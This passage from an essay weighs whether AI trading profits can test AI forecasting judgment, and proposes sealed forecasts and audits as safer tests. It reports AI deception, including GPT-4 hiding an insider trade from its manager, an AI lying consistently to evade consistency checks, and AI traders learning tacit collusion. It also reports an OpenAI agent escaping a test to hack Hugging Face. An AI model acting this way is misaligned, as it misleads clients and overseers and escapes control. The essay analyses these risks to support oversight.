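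Alexander then estimated the ceiling in three ways, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores about 100. For the first estimate, he assumed that the best possible AI will improve on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models. For the second, he assumed that AI will beat Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters.

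The third comes from chess, where the best engines can now give a top human a head start of about 2.4 pawns and still win. Alexander rounds this to three pawns, which is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He assumes top forecasters are equally far from the best possible forecasting.

Alexander explains what the scores mean by imagining a market that top forecasters have priced at 50% and asking what probability the best possible AI would give, on average, to events that happen.

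| Basis of the estimate | Ceiling score | Average probability on events that happen | Typical gap between the AI's forecast and the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 54% | 14 points |
| Samotsvety against other superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 17 points |
| Chess engines against humans | 85 | 62% | 24 points |

The last column isn't in Alexander's essay, but it follows from his figures if the AI's probabilities match how often events happen. Suppose the AI says 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so its average probability on them is 0.64² + 0.36², or 54%. The average is therefore only 4 points above a market price of 50%, even though the AI disagrees with that price by 14 points on every question.

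All three estimates are fragile. The first two add one more improvement of a guessed size, with no evidence that it would be the last. The second also relies on a score of 50 from Samotsvety's own account of its record. A reviewer told Alexander that 40 might be more realistic in messier conditions, which would cut the team's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5 and the estimated ceiling from 65 to 45. The third triples the same uncertain lead, and nobody knows whether forecasters are as far from perfection as chess players are. Alexander also warns that the scale is logarithmic and that some of his rough arithmetic came from AI.

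Waiting to see where AI stops improving may not settle the question either. In work described by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, Charles Rahal and Jiani Yan argue that in open, changing systems, unless predictions are already perfect, we can never know whether they could still improve. New data or a better method might always lead to further improvement.

The ceiling affects how much a profit test can reveal. Even the lowest estimate in the table would leave room for large profits. An AI using Kelly betting would gain 14 cents on average on each 50-cent contract, before fees, and would need only about 75 bets to match the growth that took 935 bets with a four-point edge. But prices in the most liquid markets may be much closer to the ceiling. If the best possible forecaster typically differed from a 50% price by only 3 points, and fees were 2 cents, the same growth would take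 about 15,000 bets, so even an AI that forecast as well as possible could make very little profit.

Such an AI might still be far better than people at designing an engine or checking a proof. Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things other than forecasting, and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. If nobody can forecast much better than a good team of experts, forecasts would also be easier to oversee, because an AI that disagreed strongly with the team would probably be wrong.

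### Ability and honesty

A trader who bets against their own estimate expects to lose money, so an AI's profitable trades are some evidence of what it estimates. But the AI can misstate its estimate when giving advice without expecting to lose money. It could estimate a 30% chance that a merger will collapse, trade on that figure, and tell a client the chance is 10%. If it did this often, its advice would score badly once the mergers were decided, but a question that never settles has no outcome to score the advice against.

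This can happen without any plan to deceive. Astral Codex Ten describes how current chatbots, at worst, work out a user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it back. Companies or governments could also build their own biases into a model. Alexander's remedy is to let AIs bet against one another, so that the biased ones lose money. That should work for elections, but not for the effects of immigration over many decades, because those bets would take too long to settle.

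An evaluator can compare what an AI says about an event with how it bets on it. A consistent gap would be a serious warning, but finding no gap would be less reassuring, because an AI can often tell which answers somebody will check. An answer about next month's inflation figure will obviously be checked, while one about the year 2060 won't be for decades.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If depositors trust an AI that gives a healthy bank a 90% chance of failing, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A forecast of 2% might have kept the bank open. Fluri and colleagues point out that several forecasts can each be accurate once people have reacted to them. The AI would score well with either forecast here, even though the first led to the bank's failure.

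### Checking answers against one another

Consistency checks can find some errors before the outcome is known. If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win without doing so. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Such checks can find blunders even in a system with an excellent record. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. In one position it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move its estimate fell to 0%. Counting only wins would miss mistakes like this, just as total profit can hide a few terrible judgments among thousands of good ones.

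*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures an AI's inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against its answers. If an AI gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a bettor can sell it a $1 contract on each for 60 cents. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

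*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculates the largest guaranteed profit across a whole set of related questions. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two separate ranges for a share's return, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined, which is 3.34 points more than the sum of the two. Exploiting this gap takes three bets of equal size, so the guaranteed profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

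They tested 15 models on 100 combinations of share and date. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The method works equally well on distant events. Andrews and Sarkar used it on one model's forecasts of share returns two, five and ten years ahead.

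Only some checks are a good guide to accuracy. In the tests by Paleka and colleagues, the most informative check was whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. On one set of questions, violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error. For the simpler rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. Part of any such correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

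A forecaster can also be consistent and wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. An AI that always answers 50% would pass several of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. When they adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This reduced violations of logical consistency by 82% to 90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without the extra training, given the same task as the second model, also produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but their Brier score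 was 4% worse than that of the original forecasts.

The checks may become less useful for ranking the best models. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading models' probabilities for the parts of a problem added up to their answer for the whole. Two models were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average, though large inconsistencies were still a sign of inaccurate answers in every model. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews also proposes training models directly for coherence, which would make a good score on the same checks less informative.

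Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might catch lies, on the assumption that the truth is easier to tell consistently. But a capable AI could lie consistently. To win approval for a project, it could report a 60% chance of success instead of 40%, lower the chance of failure to match, and adjust the probability of every intermediate step. Asking each question in a separate session makes such a lie harder to maintain. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model's inconsistency almost disappeared when they asked all 14 related questions at once, so consistency within a single conversation is weak evidence of honesty.

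### Forecasts that take decades to settle

The only way to test an AI's long-range forecasting directly is to wait for the outcomes. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes small exercises in forecasting 10, 25, 50 and 100 years ahead, which were part of Philip Tetlock's research on expert political judgment. The last of these forecasts will resolve in 2097.

The paper recommends questions about slow-moving subjects that are neither too hard nor too easy to predict, such as the spread of nuclear weapons or countries' rankings by income and life expectancy. Nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years in advance, so failing to do so proves little. Correctly predicting that a stable border will stay where it is also proves little, since almost anyone can do it.

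These forecasts can reveal a weakness that daily trading would never show, such as a habit of assuming current trends will continue. But rare changes provide little evidence. Suppose an AI correctly gives each of many borders a 2% chance of changing within 25 years, while experts say 4%. A test would need about 470 independent borders for the outcomes to be, typically, 20 times as likely under the AI's forecasts as under the experts'. And borders aren't independent, as the break-up of the Soviet Union showed by changing many at once.

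The AI will also be long out of use by then. A developer could preserve the model, but we would mainly learn whether people in 2026 had been right to trust it. The benchmark by Paleka and colleagues is a compromise. It has 3,000 consistency checks on questions that settle by 2028, so an evaluator can score an AI's consistency now and its accuracy later.

Some researchers have designed markets for questions that will never settle, in which traders are paid according to one another's reports. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets reward truthful answers only if all traders start from the same beliefs. Copies of one AI would come closer to meeting that condition than people do, but they might all make the same mistake.

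### Asking what a decision would change

Governments and companies often want to know what a choice would cause, and ordinary trading profits don't directly test whether a trader can predict this. Conditional markets are meant to test it. For example, traders might bet on Tesla's share price in a market that refunds all bets unless the board dismisses Elon Musk, while a second market refunds all bets unless he stays. Under a proposal called futarchy, the board would choose the option with the higher predicted share price.

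The main problem, as the blogger Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, is that a conditional market's price shows what traders expect if they learn of a decision, which can differ from the decision's effect. Suppose dismissing Musk would slightly help Tesla, but traders have heard that the head of the board hates Musk and might damage the company out of spite. A dismissal would suggest that the rumour was true, so the share price in the market conditional on his dismissal would be lower even though dismissing him was a good idea. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made a similar argument in 2015, using an imaginary election in which a society that follows its conditional markets makes the wrong choice.

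Letting the market decide doesn't fully solve this. In Dynomight's example, a trader knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Only the coin with the higher market price gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but the trader will pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

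The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, replied that prices will settle on whichever estimate earns traders the most money, and that decision-makers should use it. Dynomight asked which assumptions would make that estimate equal the decision's effect. Another commenter argued that the distortion mostly affects options the market is unlikely to choose, so the best option might still rank first.

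Random choice solves this problem more cleanly. If a decision-maker picks an option by lottery in 1% of cases and settles bets only on those cases, the choice can't reveal hidden information. An AI that profits from such bets has shown that it can predict the effects of decisions. However, collecting 935 settled bets would take about 93,500 decisions. An online shop could make that many when testing prices, but no government would choose between war and peace by lottery.

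Alexander suggests asking an AI how a choice would affect the outcome. A conditional forecast might give Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning the presidency if the Democrats nominate her, and Gavin Newsom only 50%, because the party would be more likely to choose a socialist during an economic crisis that voters blamed on the Republicans. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in any given year. After reading a draft of Alexander's article, FutureSearch added a feature that forecasts the effect of the choice itself. That forecast may well be right, but the party will nominate only one candidate, so nobody will see how the other would have done.

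## What does a profit test encourage developers to build?

Developers tend to improve whatever a well-known test measures. While an exam encourages them to build an AI that answers questions well, a profit test gives them a reason to build one with a brokerage account, a fast connection to the exchange and permission to trade without human approval.

### What the score rewards

A profit test can make a supervised AI's judgment look worse than that of an equally good unsupervised one. For example, two developers might each have an AI that correctly gives an event a 54% chance when the contract costs 50 cents. One developer lets its AI buy immediately. The other has a person approve every trade, and the price rises to 52 cents while that person reads the AI's reasoning. The unsupervised AI needs about 935 bets for a twentyfold gain, and the supervised one needs about 3,730.

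Approval also limits the number of bets. A person who spends two minutes on each trade can review about 240 in an eight-hour day. If the AI could otherwise make 2,400 independent bets a day, Grinold's law implies that its information ratio will fall by about two-thirds, and it will need a record ten times as long to demonstrate skill with the same statistical confidence.

Trading profits can also pay for more trading. In the earlier capacity example, a $100 million portfolio earned about $103,000 a day, or $26 million a year, which the developer could spend on computing power, data and a larger account. Pausing the AI for a month to investigate behavior that engineers don't understand would cost the developer more than $2 million in lost profit.

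In 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software mistake. It had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers, and old code on the eighth began sending millions of unintended orders. The mistake did not involve AI, but an AI trader with the same speed and access could turn a bad decision into a similar loss before anyone stopped it.

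### Who would announce a success?

A developer whose AI beats the market has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity attracts imitators. That silence distorts the public evidence. Suppose 100 developers test AI traders and ten have a real edge. If the profit test has 80% power at a 5% significance threshold, eight of those ten will pass, along with four or five of the other 90. If everyone who passes publishes, about 64% of the published successes are real. If all the lucky developers publish but only one of the eight skilled ones does, that share falls to about 18%.

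Lucky developers won't know at first that they were lucky, so some will keep quiet too. But once they trade on the strategy with more money, they will probably find that the profits have stopped. They can still use the old record to sell subscriptions or raise investment.

Researchers whose AI traders failed have no edge to protect and can publish freely. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from people who are selling something or whose systems didn't work, and readers can learn little from it about the best private systems. There will be exceptions, since a company that sells access to its models might gain more from announcing a success than from trading on it. Still, this gap in the public evidence is a serious weakness in a test meant to show the public when AI judgment has overtaken human judgment.

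### Traders that learn to hold back

An AI that learns from its profits may also find ways to earn more without forecasting any better. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market. Several AI traders know what an asset is worth, while other traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. The AI traders use reinforcement learning, trying orders of different sizes and gradually favouring those that have earned the most. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

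They nevertheless learned to make more money than they would have by competing. A simplified example shows where the extra profit comes from. Two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and each share either trader buys raises the price both pay by 1 cent.

| What the traders do | Shares bought by each | Rise in price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 333 | $6.67 | $1,111 |
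| Both hold back | 250 | $5.00 | $1,250 |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 250 and 375 | $6.25 | $938 and $1,406 |

Holding back raises each trader's profit by 12.5%, although neither knows any more about the share. It also leaves the price less accurate, because their trades close only half of the $10 gap instead of two thirds.

Each trader could earn an extra $156 by buying 375 shares while the other holds back. Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms can learn to deter this with a "price-trigger" strategy. If the price rises more than it would if both held back, a trader treats this as a sign that its rival bought too much and goes back to competing. The rival then earns $139 less per round than if both had held back, so after two rounds it has lost more than the $156 it gained.

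A price trigger works only if the traders can tell a rival's order from random trading. In the simulations, price triggers emerged when there was little random trading and many investors paid little attention to new information. The algorithms still held back under other conditions, because of a learning flaw that Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning bias". A large order loses a lot of money when random trades move the price the wrong way. After a few such losses, an algorithm may stop placing large orders and never discover that they are profitable on average. An algorithm that overrates large orders after good luck keeps placing them, so it soon learns what they really earn. When all the traders become too cautious in this way, they all earn more.

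Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers say there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". That is a fair objection to the word, and it may matter in court. But the problem for a profit test remains, because the traders earned more than they would have earned from their knowledge under competition.

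It is less clear how often this would happen in real markets. The simulated traders were simple learning programs that repeatedly met the same rivals, whereas real markets have many traders and new ones can enter. A newcomer who doesn't hold back would take some of the extra profit. An evaluator could therefore test the AI in a simulated market with unfamiliar rivals and see whether it keeps its advantage.

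### Breaking rules for money

Training an AI to maximise profit can also reward misconduct, because a fine reduces profit only if someone catches the offence. If an illegal trade has a 98% chance of earning $10,000 and a 2% chance of losing $100,000, it gains $7,800 on average. Unless the developer adds a separate penalty, training on profit will favour such trades.

In a 2023 simulation, GPT-4 traded on an inside tip while under pressure to make money, then hid its reason from its manager. Newer models have since deceived people in other tests when doing so helped them reach a goal. Outside simulations, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). That agent wasn't trading, but an agent that could break into a company's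 computers could also read its results before publication and trade on them, and a profit test would count the gain as good forecasting.

### AI agents at retail brokers

Ordinary investors can already give an AI access to an account. In May, the American broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents. The agents could trade only shares at first, but Robinhood said that options, cryptocurrency, event contracts and futures would follow. It also suggested that customers could have an agent backtest a strategy and then trade on that strategy automatically. As the earlier examples showed, backtests are easy to misread, and these customers would be using them to trade their own savings.

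At the end of September, Robinhood began offering ready-made trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, which can be as simple as buying $200 of Ford shares (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers can also set up a "Loop", a standing instruction to check the market every morning or look for opportunities overnight.

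The agent can use only the money in a separate account, and customers can limit the size of its trades. 卜 reports in *睡着觉也能炒股？* that agents ask for approval before each trade by default. Roberts describes approval as optional, so customers can presumably turn it off. Customers who want their agent to trade while they sleep have an obvious reason to turn it off.

More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents by late September, using the version from May. Robinhood counts nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or about 200 per account, so most are probably requests for information rather than trades. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers connect agents.

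Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) points out that most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or do worse than the market. Some agents will still produce spectacular results by chance. If 150,000 unskilled accounts had independent returns, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 after a year, and its owner might sincerely believe the agent was a genius.

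### When many agents trade alike

The accounts won't trade independently, because customers choose from a short list of models. Suppose 100,000 agents each trade $1,000 of a share that trades $1 billion a day and typically moves 2% a day. If each agent decides independently whether to buy or sell, most of the orders cancel out, and the square-root law predicts that the price will move less than 0.04%. If they all sell, it predicts a fall of about 0.6%. That is a small move, but in a share that trades only $20 million a day, the same orders would be five times the normal volume.

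Larger firms could have a greater effect, since they trade more money and often borrow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that advanced AI strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify shocks. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank is now testing how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

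The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has similar concerns. In draft guidance from June 2026, it warned that shared models and data could push institutions towards the same behaviour and deepen a downturn, according to The Asian Banker. In a letter published in August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that growing use of borrowed money in bond and share markets could amplify a future fall in prices (FSB, 2026). The International Monetary Fund had advised regulators in October 2024 to review circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after large price moves, and to collect more information from investment firms that aren't banks.

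In its final guidance of 15 October, which isn't legally binding, the board tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The board dropped a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", arguing that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

The American brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, went further in December. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it suggested that brokers keep AI agents out of trading and payment systems altogether, log their activity in detail and make clear who has the authority to shut them down. These are suggestions, and FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* already lists "trade execution agents" among the types of agent FINRA observes. But a profit test with real money depends on the access to trading systems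 that FINRA suggests withholding.

### Who is liable?

Robinhood said in its May disclosures that it doesn't supervise or audit customers' agents and that customers bear all the risk of the agents' orders. In September it compared acting on an agent's suggestion to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison seems weaker for agents that Robinhood now offers inside its app, and Roberts notes that it's unclear who would be liable if something went wrong.

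Seven Democratic members of Congress sent a letter with 13 questions about this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, when an AI developer would have to register as an investment adviser, and whether similarly trained agents could cause herding. They requested answers by 31 July, but the SEC still hadn't replied in August, according to the blog elmerdata.ai.

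A broker's duties are somewhat clearer when it uses its own AI agents. The law firm Snell & Wilmer takes FINRA's previous annual report to mean that the duties to supervise and keep records change materially once an AI can act instead of just producing text.

Crimes that require intent are a harder problem. Securities fraud usually requires scienter, meaning that someone knew the conduct was wrong or intended it. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace scienter if no person is behind the crime. The same question applies to algorithms that learn to hold back, since nobody agreed that they would. Regulators could hold the firm that runs an agent responsible for its trades, regardless of intent. That would give developers a reason to check how an AI makes its money, but only if they expected someone to detect the offence.

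### Keeping the evidence without the trader

An evaluator can test how well an AI judges the future without letting it trade, for example by collecting sealed forecasts. Before a deadline, the developer writes the AI's probabilities into a file, adds a long random number, and publishes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. After the event, the developer releases the file, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. The random number prevents rivals from working out a forecast early by hashing every possible percentage.

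The evaluator then compares the forecasts with market prices at the deadline. Speed no longer matters, and a person can review each forecast without hurting the AI's score. The AI also gains nothing by holding back its orders, and an overconfident forecast lowers its score even if betting on that forecast would have made money.

However, sealing a forecast doesn't prevent cherry-picking. For ten yes-or-no events, a developer could seal 1,024 files, one for each combination of answers, and open only the one that proved correct. The evaluator should fix the number of files in advance and treat any unopened file as a loss of the largest stake the rules allow.

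Sealed forecasts don't show how much the AI's trades would have moved the price, or whether it could have traded at the quoted price at all. For example, only 20 contracts might be available at 50 cents. The evaluator can reduce this problem by using only markets with enough money on offer near the quoted price.

A paper portfolio held by a third party, such as a university or an auditor, also tests how well the AI chooses and sizes its positions. FutureSearch publishes its own paper portfolio, but an outside record-keeper can stop a developer from quietly deleting accounts that lost money. The record-keeper can also deduct fees and estimated price impact. In the $100 million example, impact reduced the daily alpha from 18.4 to 10.3 basis points. If the impact estimate were wrong by up to a quarter, the true figure could be between about 8.3 and 12.3.

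Paper trading can't prove that a real trader would have found someone to trade with. Suppose an AI offers 49 cents for a contract that will be worth 54 cents after good news or 46 cents after bad news, with equal chances. If the paper record counts every offer as filled, it shows an average profit of 1 cent. In a real market, nobody sells at 49 cents after good news, so the AI buys only after bad news and loses 3 cents. Requiring the AI to accept prices that others have already offered removes most of this error.

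The evaluator can let the AI trade a small amount of real money to prove that its trades are possible. The AI might start with $10,000 and no ability to borrow, and the evaluator would withdraw any gains each evening. The AI would pay real fees and trade against real people, but could lose only a limited amount. Even with an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day, it would earn about $4,600 a year, too little to pay for much expansion.

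A small account can't show how the AI would perform with $100 million. A limit on losses doesn't prevent misconduct, since an agent with $10,000 can still act on stolen information. The limit has to cover all of a developer's accounts combined, because 1,000 accounts of that size would hold $10 million.

The evaluator could combine these methods by scoring sealed forecasts on thousands of questions and making a random sample of the matching trades with real money. If 80 of 100 sampled orders were filled, the evaluator would know the fill rate to within about 8 percentage points. A person could place these orders, so the AI wouldn't need access to a trading account. An investor would still want to know how much money the strategy could handle, but that matters much less for testing the AI's judgment.

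### Would trading firms build these agents anyway?

Changing the test may make little difference to trading firms, because a firm that could make $26 million a year from an AI trader already has a strong reason to build one. The Bank of England has warned that firms are already using AI in trading (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*). JPMorgan has talked publicly about agents that can run for hours without human help, although its chief analytics officer said that security concerns meant longer-running agents weren't yet ready for corporate use.

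The objection is weaker for companies that build general-purpose models. They earn their money mainly by selling AI, so the prestige of beating the market might influence them more than the trading profits would. A general model trained to maximise trading profit could also bring any bad habits it learned to its work for millions of other users, whereas a trading firm's specialised agent would mostly keep such habits inside the firm. Nobody has shown that habits learned in trading would carry over like this, but a test based on sealed forecasts avoids the risk with few drawbacks.

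If firms will build AI traders anyway, evaluators could also learn from existing ones. A firm with a real edge won't publish its records, but it might show them to an auditor who promised to release only a score. The auditor would need to see the profits, the AI's original forecasts, and a list of every version the firm had tried.
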